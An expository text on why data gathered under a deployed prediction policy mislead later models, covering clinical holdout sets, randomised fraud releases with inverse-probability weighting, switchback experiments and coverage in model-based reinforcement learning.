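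An accurate estimate of a patient's risk without treatment shows how much the patient needs help, but not how much treatment would reduce that risk. One group of patients in an earlier example had a 40% risk with or without treatment, so treating them wouldn't lower it. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a review of clinical models, warns that a high predicted risk doesn't establish that a particular therapy will help. To treat the patients who would benefit most, a hospital has to estimate their risk both with and without treatment, which requires data in which similar patients were treated differently.

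Data collected with the policy switched off are the wrong choice for forecasting what will happen once people act on the predictions. In the roadworks example, road A was 3 minutes slower than road B before the app posted forecasts, and about 1.67 minutes slower once drivers had adjusted to them. An authority deciding whether drivers need a warning at all should use the first figure, but a delivery company planning next week's routes should use the second, and will need new data if the app changes its policy.

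## Holdout sets: how many people to leave unscored

Records from before a score's launch go out of date, and once doctors use the score for everyone, the hospital stops producing new records of care given without it. The holdout set that Liley and colleagues suggested is one remedy. In *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2025) worked out when a holdout set is worthwhile and how large it should be.

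Before the next update, the hospital picks patients at random and computes no score for them. Their doctors treat them as if the score didn't exist, and every treatment remains available. Once the outcomes are known, the developer fits the next model to these patients alone. The hospital then uses that model for everyone except the next holdout set. Holding patients out shortly before the update is best, because the data are still fresh when the new model takes over.

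A holdout set also helps explain why a complication rate has changed. If the rate is 30% among scored patients and 50% among those held out, the score accounts for the difference. If it is 30% in both groups, something else has lowered the risk, such as the new antibiotic in the earlier example.

### Risk with and without the score

Let *f* be the risk that patients with given features face when no score is in use, and *g* their risk when doctors use a particular score. Both can change over time. Held-out patients provide data on *f*, and scored patients on *g*.

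Using only patients who were scored but not treated would let everyone be scored, but it isn't enough to estimate *f*, because *f* is the risk under ordinary care, which includes some treatment. In the earlier example, where doctors treated the 25 patients in 100 who looked unwell, *f* is 34%.

Now suppose the score prompts doctors to treat 25 of the other 75 patients, cutting the risk for those 25 from 40% to 8%. Complications then occur in 4 of the patients who looked unwell, 2 of the newly treated and 20 of the 50 who remain untreated, so *g* is 26%. The rate among scored but untreated patients is 40%, which matches neither *f* nor *g* because leaving out the treated patients removes the sickest people and the benefit of their treatment.

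A strict treatment rule makes matters worse because, if doctors treat everyone above a threshold, the records contain no untreated patients with high scores. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues do accept one natural substitute, the patients of doctors who never adopted the score. This works only if those doctors and their patients are typical.

Like the original policy-free records, a holdout set would show the 34% risk under ordinary care. That risk reflects the treatment doctors already give, so a hospital deciding who should get the treatment would still have to correct for it.

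Doctors can also contaminate the holdout set if they learn from the score which patients to worry about and apply that lesson to unscored patients. If the habit would last without the score, it becomes part of ordinary practice, and the holdout set correctly measures the new *f*. If the habit would fade, the hospital could assign separate doctors to the unscored patients.

### Why the other strategies cost more

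Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare a holdout set with three other strategies. The *cost* of a score here is the extra risk of a bad outcome from using it instead of one that equals *f* exactly.

| Strategy | What the hospital uses | Error that remains with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout | A model fitted to recent unscored patients | Changes in *f* since the last update |
| No update | The original model | All changes in *f* since launch |
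| Naive update | A model fitted to scored patients | The gap between *f* and *g*, plus recent changes |
| Alternative | Any other method with a lasting bias | That bias, by definition |

Their main theorem concerns a population in which *N* people arrive each year at a steady rate. It assumes that:

- *f* and the mix of patients change gradually, and the changes in *f* are unpredictable and too large to ignore;
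- a model's average squared error falls in proportion to 1/*n* when the developer fits it to *n* people;
- an accurate score would reduce bad outcomes, and the cost per scored person is proportional to the score's average squared error as an estimate of *f*.

Suppose the hospital updates the model every *δ* years and holds out *n* people each time. Ignoring constants, the yearly cost has three main parts. Holding people out adds *n*/*δ*, because there are 1/*δ* updates a year. Fitting the model to only *n* people makes it less accurate, which adds *N*/*n*. The model also becomes outdated between updates, which adds at most *Nδ*.

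A larger holdout set raises the first cost and lowers the second, while more frequent updates raise the first and lower the third. If *n* is *N*^(1/3) and *δ* is 1/*N*^(1/3), all three equal *N*^(2/3). With a million people a year, that would mean 100 updates with 100 people held out for each, and each part of the cost would be 10,000. If the population grew eightfold, the total would only quadruple. (The proof overstates the cost of ageing. Since cost depends on squared error, the same assumptions allow *Nδ*² in place of *Nδ*, which would lower the exponent from 2/3 to 3/5.)

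Without updates, the model's average error depends on how far *f* has moved and is the same for a thousand patients as for a million, so the total cost grows in proportion to *N*. The alternative strategy has the same problem because its bias doesn't shrink as *N* grows.

Under naive updating, the average cost per person over any two consecutive periods can't fall below a certain amount, however many records the hospital has. If the current score is accurate, doctors use it to prevent many bad outcomes. This opens a wide gap between *f* and *g*, so the next model, which is fitted to *g*, is badly wrong. If the current score is inaccurate, it does harm in the current period.

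The theorem's *N*^(2/3) rate holds only if updates become more frequent as the population grows. If updates follow a fixed schedule, such as every five years, losses from the model ageing between them make the holdout strategy's total loss grow in proportion to *N* too. Its advantage is then that, in a large population, it does about as well as a hospital could if it were able to get the same data without leaving anyone unscored.

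The result for the alternative strategy also follows from its definition, so it can't show that any particular rival has a lasting bias. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue separately that most rivals do, because many different versions of *f* are consistent with the features, scores and outcomes of scored patients. Hardt's method of recovering the untreated risk from two retrainings avoids this problem only by assuming that the response is linear and nothing else changes. Records of treatment could also help, but it is hard to tell how much the score influenced a doctor's decision.

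### Choosing the size

For a fixed schedule, the sizing problem reduces to one formula. Suppose a hospital will see 10,000 patients and holds out *n* of them. Each held-out patient costs 1 unit, which is the expected harm from having no score instead of a perfect one. Each scored patient costs 100/*n*, because a model fitted to more people is more accurate. The total is

*n* + (100/*n*)(10,000 − *n*) = *n* + 1,000,000/*n* − 100.

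| Patients held out | Cost to them | Cost to scored patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 200 | 4,900 | 5,100 |
| 500 | 500 | 1,900 | 2,400 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,900 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 2,400 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 5,100 |

The best holdout size is 1,000 people. With only 100 held out, the model is so poor that the hospital would do about as well with no score. Holding out 800 too few is as bad as holding out 4,000 too many, so a hospital that is unsure should choose the larger size.

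In this example, the best *n* is 10 times the square root of the population. A population of a million needs a holdout set of 10,000, which is 1% of the people instead of 10%. A clinic with 500 patients would have to hold out about 224, nearly half of them.

In practice, hospitals have to estimate how much harm patients suffer with and without a score. They can estimate the harm without a score from existing policy-free records. The developer can fit models to samples of different sizes from those records to find how accuracy improves with *n*. Translating a model's error into harm to patients is harder. A hospital could measure this by giving some patients scores from deliberately weaker models, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider that ethically doubtful and mention expert opinion as another option.

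The R package *OptHoldoutSize* includes two methods for finding the best size from these estimates. The first assumes that the cost per scored patient follows a simple declining curve. The second fits a flexible curve and chooses which sizes to examine next. In simulations, the first method was more precise when its assumption held, but it chose a size far from the best when the true curve had a bump.

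### A score for pre-eclampsia

Their main application is ASPRE, a score that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a complication involving high blood pressure that can endanger her and the baby. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks itself, so doctors try to give it only to women likely to benefit.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues considered a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year. Refitting the score every five years makes *N* 400,000. They assumed that the tenth of women with the highest estimated risk take aspirin, and that it cuts their risk by 63%. (The paper describes this as a cut *to* 63%, but its formulas leave 37% of the risk.)

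The first method gave a best holdout size of 12,684 pregnancies (90% confidence interval 10,811 to 14,556), and the second gave 13,313. The researchers recommend about 12,000, or 3% of pregnancies. The exact size matters little because the two estimates imply almost the same number of cases over five years, 8,177 and 8,164.

The estimated risk of pre-eclampsia is 2.354% for women held out and 2.034% for women with a score. That is about one extra case for every 310 women held out, or about 41 in total. Using the score for the other 387,000 women would prevent about 1,240 cases.

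These figures are rough. The researchers had no access to the original ASPRE data, so they estimated the learning curve from synthetic data designed to resemble it. The standard error of the 2.354% figure is about 0.16 percentage points, half the difference between the two groups. The calculation illustrates well how to choose a holdout size, but a health service should repeat it with real records before acting on it.

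### The ethics of withholding a score

A holdout set denies some patients a score that could help them, yet doctors are supposed to act in each patient's interest, which normally means using any reliable information available. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, describe this as a conflict between the welfare of the people held out and the welfare of patients as a whole.

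Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the other strategies are worse, because they give everyone an inaccurate score instead of leaving a few people without one. They give a deliberately exaggerated example. A group of women has a 60% risk of pre-eclampsia under ordinary care. Doctors see the score and give them all aspirin, and the risk falls to 2%. A naive update then gives these women a score of 2%, which falsely reassures their doctors, and the risk rises to 70%, higher than it would have been without a score.

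This is a strong argument against naive updating, but a hospital can also keep the old score. Whether that is worse than using a holdout set depends on the size of the population and how much benefit the old score has lost. In the sizing example, the best holdout set loses an average of 19% of a perfect score's benefit per patient, so keeping the old score is better until it has lost that much. The break-even point is only 2% in a population of a million but 69% for the clinic with 500 patients, where even a quite poor old score could be the better choice.

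For ASPRE, the holdout set would be worthwhile if the old score eventually prevented at least 3% fewer cases than a refitted one. The researchers expect the score to become less accurate as the population changes, but they don't estimate how quickly.

Even if the total is favourable, the arrangement may also be unfair to the woman who bears the extra risk for the benefit of later patients. Holding people out just before an update reduces her loss, because the old score is least accurate then. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede that a health service must accept a worse score where it is unacceptable to leave even one person unscored. They consider holdout sets easier to defend for conditions such as tooth decay, which isn't life-threatening and for which ordinary care is often good enough.

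Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices better, but volunteers are rarely typical, and a model fitted to them may be less accurate for everyone else. Chislett and colleagues add that consent wouldn't excuse serious harm. Holding out whole hospitals or districts chosen at random lets each doctor treat all patients alike, but care then depends on where a patient lives, and a few districts may not represent the country. Choosing individuals at random gives the most representative data and spreads the burden evenly across social groups, but it withholds the score from people who haven't agreed to go without it.

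### Alternatives that leave fewer people without help

The reply is weaker where the hospital has good records of treatment. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) describes models that predict risk under a specified treatment plan, such as taking no blood-pressure drugs during the prediction period. Doctors can use them again at later visits, although one version needs the patient's values from the first visit. Unlike a holdout set, such models need reliable estimates of what each treatment does. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that other methods may cost less than a holdout set where such detail about treatment is available.

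If a hospital treats everyone above a threshold, it can compare patients just above it with patients just below it, who should be nearly identical apart from the treatment. This approach is called regression discontinuity, and *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (2025) extends it to models and thresholds that change over time. Nobody has to go unscored, but the comparison fails if doctors or patients can adjust the inputs to get the treatment. It also estimates the treatment's effect only near the threshold, so it can't replace a holdout set as training data for the whole population.

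A hospital that mainly wants to test a model can use data from both the treated and control groups of a randomised trial. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, note that the usual test of how well a model predicts untreated outcomes uses only the control group. Their method adds the treated patients, reweighted to resemble people who would or wouldn't have had the outcome without treatment. In their experiments, this picked the better of competing models more reliably than using the control group alone. Pausing the treatment for everyone would also give unbiased data, but the staff who deliver it would need other work during the pause. The hospital could also randomise individual treatment decisions and still score every patient.

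### Updating in practice and in law

Chislett and colleagues wrote in 2024 that holdout sets were not yet standard. Updates of any kind seem to be uncommon. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models in clinical use and found that only 7 had been updated. The review gives the method for 6 of these, either recalibration (adjusting the scores to match observed rates) or removing predictors. Recalibrating to the outcomes of scored patients can introduce the same bias as naive updating.

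Some of the researchers behind the holdout proposal faced this problem when they updated a score for emergency hospital admissions in Scotland. Nobody had planned for it when the original score went into use, so they gave each patient the higher of the old score and a refitted one. This protects patients whose refitted score is low only because treatment worked. But a patient's score can never fall below the old one, even if the underlying risk has dropped, and the researchers don't recommend the method for general use. They advise developers to plan for updates before deploying a score.

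Regulation affects which plans are feasible. Liley and colleagues reported in 2021 that the European Union treated an updated score as a new product that needed its own approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration proposed in 2019 letting developers update a model without fresh approval if they monitored its performance. Liley and colleagues called this proposal potentially seriously flawed because naive updating introduces bias. Monitoring would be safer if it included unscored patients, because a correct score can look inaccurate when it is checked only on scored patients.

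In Britain, a score that prescribes a particular treatment counts as a medical device, so developers offer many scores for information only. Doctors can then respond as they see fit, which makes their responses harder to record and strengthens the case for a holdout set. British law doesn't necessarily require patients' consent to train a model on their health records, but Chislett and colleagues make clear that this doesn't settle whether a hospital may withhold a score from patients without asking them.

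## Randomising some decisions while the policy stays on

A holdout set switches the policy off for a whole group of people. This would be expensive for a payments company that blocks fraud, because every stolen card in the group would work. The company can instead keep the policy on for everyone and randomly reverse a small share of its decisions.

The company needs a method like this because it never learns whether a blocked payment was fraudulent, just as a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*. The hidden outcomes can differ a lot from the visible ones. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses data from Kreditech, a German lender that granted 1,967 small loans without scoring the applicants. These borrowers defaulted 1.7 times as often as those Kreditech had accepted in the usual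 way. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) warn that testing a credit model only on accepted borrowers overstates its accuracy, because an earlier model chose them as the safest applicants.

Retraining on accepted cases can go badly wrong even if nobody responds to the model. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a deliberately crude example. All applicants would repay, but 90% are of one type and 10% of another. The model has a single parameter, θ, which can't be negative. At θ = 0 it gives both types a 50% chance of repaying, and a higher θ raises the prediction for the small group and lowers it for the large one. With complete records, the best θ is 0. But a lender that starts with any higher value and accepts only people with a predicted chance of at least 50% gets repayment records only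 for the small group. They all repay, so retraining pushes θ to its upper limit, however high that is, and the lender never learns that the other 90% would have repaid too.

### Letting some blocked payments through

Michael Manapat, then a manager at the payments company Stripe, described a remedy in a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. In his example, a company launches a fraud model, retrains it a year later with the same method and features, and gets a much worse model. Fraudsters adapt, but Manapat attributes most of the decline to the first model, which had blocked the frauds it recognised and so kept them out of the new training data. He wrote in the abstract of his 2015 talk of the same name that the next model will mostly learn to detect whatever the first one missed.

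The remedy is to let through a random 5% of the payments the model would block. Manapat illustrates this with invented figures. Out of a million payments, 900,000 score below the threshold and go through, and 10,000 of them are fraudulent. The other 100,000 score above it. The company lets through 5,000 of these, and 4,000 prove fraudulent.

Each released payment represents 20 that scored above the threshold, so the 4,000 released payments that were fraudulent represent about 80,000 frauds. Adding the 10,000 frauds the model missed gives 90,000 in total. The model's *recall*, the share of all fraud that it flags, is therefore 80,000/90,000, or 0.89. Without the weights, the estimate would be 4,000/14,000, or 0.29.

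Without the random releases, the blocking rule would have stopped 89% of the 90,000 frauds. The company let 4,000 of the flagged frauds through, so it actually stopped 76,000, or 84%.

Training uses the same weights. Only 1.5% of the payments that went through were fraudulent, but weighting each released payment by 20 restores the true rate of 9%.

### Inverse-probability weighting

The general method is *inverse-probability weighting*. Let *p* be the probability that a payment goes through, and let *y* be 1 if it would prove fraudulent and 0 otherwise. If the payment goes through, the analyst counts it as *y*/*p*. If it doesn't, the analyst counts it as 0. On average, the count is

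*p* × (*y*/*p*) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *y*,

which is the correct value. The sum over all payments is therefore also correct on average. The company has to record *p* for every payment, and *p* must be above 0. No weight can make up for a kind of payment that never goes through.

An estimate can be correct on average and still be far off in a particular month. If payments are independent, each fraud adds (1 − *p*)/*p* to the variance of the total, which grows quickly as *p* shrinks. For the 80,000 frauds above the threshold, this gives:

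| Share released | Weight | Frauds let through | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| 1% | 100 | 800 | 2,800 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 80 | 8,900 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 8 | 28,300 |

The relative error depends mainly on how many frauds the company lets through, so a small business has to release a larger share of payments. With a thousand payments instead of a million, a 5% share would let through about 4 frauds, and the estimate of 80 frauds would have a standard error of 39.

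Manapat recommends releasing many payments that score just above the threshold and very few with the highest scores, which are almost certainly fraudulent. This suits a company that worries about turning away good customers, but releasing payments at a uniform rate is better for measuring recall. Suppose half of the 100,000 flagged payments have a 60% chance of being fraudulent and the other half are all fraudulent. Releasing 12% of the first half and 0.8% of the second lets through 4,000 frauds, the same as releasing 5% of everything. Compared with the uniform rate, the standard error for the number of genuine customers wrongly flagged falls from about 620 to 380, but the standard error for the number of frauds doubles from about 1,200 to 2,500.

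Very low release rates also make the results unstable. Stripe tracked its model's performance over a rolling 90-day window, and the figures jumped whenever a payment with a very large weight entered or left the window.

The company can also use the weighted records to test rules it has never deployed. To see what would happen if it raised its threshold from 50 to 62, it adds up the weights of the payments scoring above 62 and finds what share of that total comes from fraudulent payments. An A/B test, which splits live traffic between two rules, gives results only for those two.

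The variance calculation assumes that payments are independent, but a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. If the company released one attempt and blocked the rest, the outcome wouldn't show what happens when the policy is off. Manapat therefore suggests randomising whole payment sessions, so that every attempt in a session gets the same treatment.

### Current practice

*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses inverse-probability weighting to evaluate a model that screens posts for low quality. The model passes posts with low scores and sends the rest to human reviewers, so only the posts that pass lack labels. Reviewers audit a random sample of these, and the system logs each post's chance of an audit. By this measure, the model missed about 13% of low-quality posts while passing 42% of the doubtful ones without review. The previous model passed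 only 20% of the doubtful posts and missed a slightly larger share of the low-quality ones.

An audit takes a reviewer's time but doesn't require the company to act against the model's recommendation, so it costs much less than releasing a suspected fraud. It works only where someone can judge the case without changing the decision, which is impossible for a loan that the lender never made.

Pinterest also caps extreme weights, which is called *clipping*. This makes the estimate less variable but biases it. For example, if a company capped a weight of 10,000 at 1,000, it would on average count only a tenth of the cases that the weight represents. Gao and colleagues also report unweighted figures as a check.

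*Automatic Control Group Generation* (Sharma and Rouhsedaghat, 2026), a PayPal patent application, describes a control group of transactions that the system approves automatically. Some are fraudulent, and the losses grow with the number and value of the transactions. To limit losses, the proposed system takes dollar amounts into account while keeping the group representative. The application doesn't show that PayPal uses the design. If selection depends on the amount, an analyst would need to know each transaction's chance of selection, or large frauds could be under-represented.

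Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale*, an undated guide, treats choosing how to respond to a risky payment as a *contextual bandit* problem. A bandit algorithm chooses an action for each case, observes only that action's result, and balances using what has worked against trying alternatives. Stripe's options include blocking the payment and requiring extra identity checks. The guide doesn't say whether the company still releases blocked payments at random.

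Insurers face a similar choice because they learn whether a claim is fraudulent only by investigating it. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that always investigating the most suspicious claims can leave the model wrong no matter how many claims the insurer investigates. The insurer can instead choose claims at random, with probability proportional to their predicted chance of fraud. A claim with a 2% chance of fraud is then a tenth as likely to be investigated as one with a 20% chance, but it can still be selected.

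### When nothing can be left to chance

Some lenders can't approve anyone at random. Valdrighi and colleagues propose that such a lender estimate a range for each refused applicant's chance of repaying. The lender would then train its model on the actual outcomes of accepted applicants and on roughly the worst case within the range for each refused applicant.

They proved that this limits how far the retrained model can be, in each round, from the one that complete records would give. For logistic regression, the limit is proportional to the share of applicants refused multiplied by the average width of the ranges. If a lender can place each refused applicant's chance within a range 10 percentage points wide, the limit is one-tenth of what it would be if the lender knew nothing about those chances. In lending experiments, the method did nearly as well as retraining with every label. But the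 guarantee depends on the quality of the ranges, and the researchers don't guarantee that retraining will settle.

Credit analysts have long tried instead to guess how rejected applicants would have repaid, which is called *reject inference*. Kozodoi and colleagues tested it on a sample of randomly approved loans and found only modest gains. Correcting the model's evaluation was more promising, and using the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%. Reweighting accepted borrowers can't fully make up for the missing outcomes if staff reject applicants for unrecorded reasons.

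### Decisions that reveal other outcomes

Less randomisation is necessary when one decision also reveals what several others would have led to. For example, Microsoft's Azure cloud service must decide how many minutes to wait for an unresponsive machine before rebooting it. If it waits 5 minutes, engineers also learn what would have happened if it had rebooted the machine after 1, 2, 3 or 4. If the machine recovers during the wait, they learn the result of every possible waiting time.

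These records are still biased, because short waits reveal little about longer ones. In *SAYER*, Lécuyer, Kim and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of a new waiting rule from two months of data in which Azure always waited the maximum of 10 minutes. They then repeated the estimate using only the data a later, more selective rule would have collected. The second estimate was off by 9%, and adding more data of the same kind didn't reduce the error.

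The Sayer method randomises some waiting times and weights each result by the inverse of the probability that it would be revealed, instead of the probability that the system would choose that action. Suppose Azure waits 3 minutes 90% of the time and 10 minutes 10% of the time, and an engineer wants to evaluate a 6-minute wait. Ordinary inverse-probability weighting cannot evaluate this, because the system never waits exactly 6 minutes. But a 10-minute wait shows what would have happened with a 6-minute wait. If a machine takes more than 3 minutes to recover, only the 10-minute wait reveals the result, so the result gets a weight of 10. If the machine recovers within 3 minutes, either wait reveals the result, so its weight is 1.

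The method suits decisions about thresholds, such as how long to wait or how many spare machines to start. It doesn't help with a refused loan, because the lender can't see what would have happened if it had approved the loan.

### Predicting from predictions

The methods above vary an action, but in a hospital a doctor chooses the action after reading a score, and the developer may control only the score. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) suggest recording every prediction and training a second model to predict the outcome from both the features and the original prediction. Developers could then enter a different prediction and see what outcome to expect before deploying a model that makes that prediction.

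Even unlimited data may not be enough to learn how scores affect outcomes. Suppose each percentage point of a patient's score lowers the complication rate by 0.4 points, and every patient's score equals their untreated risk. A patient with a 50% untreated risk then has a 30% observed risk, and in general the observed risk is 0.6 times the untreated risk. The records would look the same if scores had no effect and the untreated risk had been 0.6 times as high all along. If the hospital halved every score, this patient's risk would be 40% under the first explanation and 30% under the second. The records can't show which explanation is right because patients with the same features always got the same score.

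Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three conditions under which the prediction's effect can be separated from that of the features:

- *The predictions are partly random.* The developer may have added the noise for another reason, such as protecting privacy.
- *The deployed model is more complex than the features' direct effect on the outcome.* If risk rises in a straight line with age but the score has bumps at certain ages, matching bumps in the outcomes must come from the score.
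- *The predictions are discrete.* If patients get either a "high" or a "low" label, a jump in outcomes at the cut-off reveals the label's effect, as in regression discontinuity.

A developer can create the first and third conditions by adding noise to the scores or by giving doctors only a "high" or "low" label. The second depends on an assumption about how features affect outcomes, which the records alone can't prove. All three results also assume that a prediction affects only the outcome of the person it concerns and doesn't change anyone's features. The results are still a good reason to log predictions, because the method is impossible without those logs.

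### Randomising between whole policies

A developer can also assign people at random to one of several complete policies, instead of randomising single decisions. Puffer, a video-streaming service for research, does this with algorithms that choose the picture quality of each short chunk of video, so every viewer gets a working algorithm.

Engineers often test a new streaming algorithm by replaying download speeds recorded under an old one. This assumes the speeds would have been the same under the new one. But a connection takes time to reach full speed, so an algorithm that requests smaller chunks may record lower speeds on the same connection.

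*CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) introduces a simulator that removes this influence. It estimates the hidden condition of the network at each step, such as its capacity, and then predicts the speed that a different algorithm would have achieved under that condition. The method relies on algorithms being assigned at random, which means that hidden conditions should have the same distribution under all of them. Training therefore pushes the model towards estimates that don't reveal which algorithm was in use.

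The researchers used more than 230,000 streaming sessions from about ten months of Puffer's trial. They left out one algorithm at a time and predicted its performance from the others' records. CausalSim's errors were on average 53% smaller than those of a simulator designed by experts and 61% smaller than those of an ordinary machine-learning model.

They also used CausalSim to adjust an algorithm that had often made videos freeze. The expert-designed simulator predicted that videos would freeze 1.34 times as often with the new version as with a rival algorithm. When they deployed it, videos froze only 0.7 times as often. This is stronger evidence than the average errors, because the two simulators gave opposite predictions about which algorithm was better, and the live test matched CausalSim's.

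CausalSim assumes that the choice of algorithm doesn't affect the underlying network conditions. This assumption is reasonable for one viewer among many, but it might fail if most users of a congested connection switched algorithms at the same time.

### Queues, markets and switchback experiments

Randomising individuals can give the wrong answer when they share a system, because treating one person can affect the others. Suppose 20 patients arrive when a clinic opens, and a doctor sees one every 10 minutes. They wait 95 minutes on average. If the clinic instead gives priority to 10 of them chosen at random, those 10 wait an average of 45 minutes and the other 10 wait 145. Comparing the two groups suggests that priority saves 100 minutes, but if everyone had priority, the average wait would still be 95.

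Statisticians call this problem *interference*. The policy has made the patients without priority wait 50 minutes longer, so they aren't a policy-free group. The same happens when a platform recommends some sellers and the others lose customers to them. Inverse-probability weighting doesn't help, since no patient's record shows the wait in a clinic without the policy. Lécuyer and colleagues exclude a similar case, decisions that affect later requests by changing a server's load.

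One solution is to randomise whole clinics, so that all the patients in a queue get the same treatment. This requires many clinics, with little movement of patients between them. If there is only one system, its operator can run a *switchback experiment*, which turns the policy on and off for everyone in alternating periods and compares the results. Google's trial of traffic routing in ten US cities used days as the periods. The order of the periods should be random, or at least balanced, so that the policy isn't always on during the busiest days.

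The weakness of switchback experiments is *carry-over*, in which one period affects the next. In the earlier example of a hospital whose doctors adopt a score gradually, the complication rate is 50% without the score and eventually 30% with it. Each month the rate moves a quarter of the way towards its new level. If the habit fades at the same speed when the hospital turns the score off, and it switches every month, the rate soon alternates between about 38.6% and 41.4%. The measured effect is less than 3 percentage points, but the true effect is 20.

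Longer periods help. If the hospital switches once a year, the average rates differ by about 11 points. If it also discards all but the last month of each period, they differ by about 19.

Carry-over can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose a shop normally makes 100 sales a day, and a policy leads 10 of the next day's customers to buy a day early. If the shop turns the policy on every other day, it makes 110 sales on days with the policy and 90 on days without it, so the policy seems to add 20 sales a day. If the shop kept the policy on every day, it would still make 100 sales a day.

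If the order is random, some "off" days follow an "on" day and others follow another "off" day. A difference between the two kinds of "off" day is a sign of carry-over, although detecting effects that build up over months would need a much longer comparison. The periods need to be long enough for the system to settle but short enough to allow many switches. With only a few switches, the effect of a new antibiotic introduced halfway through the experiment could look like an effect of the score. Running the experiment in several hospitals that switch at different times would help to separate the two effects.

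## When policy-free data misleads

Policy-free data avoid the bias that arises when a policy reacts to things nobody recorded, but they describe the system as it was before the policy changed it. A model can therefore be very accurate on policy-free records held out from training and still fail once a policy acts on its predictions.

### States that the data never contained

One cause is poor *coverage*, the extent to which the training data include the states and actions that will occur once the policy is deployed. Suppose that on ordinary mornings each of two commuter roads carries between 450 and 550 drivers, and each driver adds 0.02 minutes to a 10-minute journey. A straight-line model fits these records perfectly. But when a road has more than 650 drivers, a queue blocks a junction, and each driver above 650 adds 0.1 minutes on top of the usual 0.02. If an app sends 700 drivers down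 one road, the model predicts 24 minutes and the journey takes 29. More records of ordinary mornings wouldn't correct the model, because none would include that many drivers on one road.

Choosing actions by their predicted outcomes makes the problem worse. Suppose a delivery firm wants the fastest of 100 routes, all of which really take 20 minutes. The model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 minute on the 90 routes that drivers use often and 5 minutes on the 10 rarely used ones. The route with the lowest prediction will almost always be one of those 10, and its predicted time will average about 12 minutes. A test on held-out records would miss this because nearly all the records come from the popular routes. Researchers call the problem *model exploitation*.

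### A loop that mixes exploration with the policy's own data

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much harm poor coverage can do. They consider a developer who collects data with some exploration policy, fits a model once, and then computes the policy that performs best in the model. The exploration policy might be an open-loop experiment or an expert at the controls. "Agnostic" means that none of the developer's candidate models has to match the real system exactly. Hjalmarsson and colleagues had assumed an exact match in their case for leaving the controller on.

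For any policy, take the ratio between how often it meets a situation and how often that situation appears in the exploration data, and find the largest such ratio. If a policy spends 20% of its time in a situation that makes up 0.1% of the data, the ratio is at least 200. Let *a* be this figure for the new policy and *b* the figure for any rival policy. Then the new policy's extra cost, compared with the rival, is at most

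planning error + ½(*a* + *b*) × *H* × model error.

Here the model error is averaged over the exploration data, and *H* grows with the range of possible costs and with how far into the future they are counted. In some systems the extra cost is exactly this large.

The developer can't avoid *b*, because they can't expect to match a policy that mostly visits situations with little training data. The bigger problem is *a*, because the developer doesn't know which policy will emerge until the data have been collected, and the planner tends to choose situations whose cost the model underestimates. Exploring every situation equally would limit *a*, but the bound would then grow with the number of possible situations and actions.

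Ross and Bagnell's remedy repeats three steps:

1. Compute the best policy for the current model.
2. Collect new data, half with the exploration policy and half by running the new policy.
3. Refit the model to all the data so far.

With this loop, the bound becomes

planning error + *b* × *H* × model error,

where the model error is now an average over the rounds. The troublesome *a* has gone. The bound applies to the best of the policies the loop produces, and also to a random choice among them. In words, the loop either finds a policy nearly as good as any that the exploration data cover well, or shows that no available model fits the combined data. In the second case the developer needs a better kind of model. A single round of fitting gives no such warning, because the model can fit its training data well and still lead to a bad policy.

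The even split matters because, if exploration data made up only a small share, fitting could reduce errors on the policy's own data by allowing larger errors on the exploration data. The model would then be inaccurate in the situations that a better policy would visit, and the loop could settle on a mediocre policy.

Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and 4 controls. To learn to hover, the loop collected 100 transitions per round (each a state, an action and the state that follows) for 50 rounds, or 100 rounds when the controls acted with a delay. They tried three sources of exploration data: random variation around the desired flight path, an expert controller, and the same controller with noise added. The loop learned to hover with every source, whereas fitting without the policy's own data worked with only one source in each setting. The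 loop also eventually hovered better than the expert. An earlier method, which used the expert's data only in the first round, improved at first and then stalled.

In a harder manoeuvre, the helicopter had to circle a point four times with its nose towards the centre. The loop again worked with every source, using 50,000 transitions. These were simulations, so a bad early policy could crash the helicopter without doing any harm. A hospital or an airline running the same loop would need much tighter limits on the policies it tried.

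### Robots that practise inside a model

The helicopter study is an early example of *model-based reinforcement learning*, in which a developer learns a model of the system and uses it to find a good policy. By 2020, most of this field had shifted from broad exploration towards data from the policy itself. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) found problems with both approaches. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, a model trained only on the policy's data was inaccurate elsewhere. But a model's accuracy across all possible states showed no clear relation to how well its controller balanced the pole. The researchers altered one model so that its controller's score fell from 176 to 98, while the model's measured accuracy on the policy's data slightly improved. Training only on states very close to the ideal path also hurt, because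 the controller couldn't recover when it strayed. Coverage therefore matters most around the states that a good policy visits.

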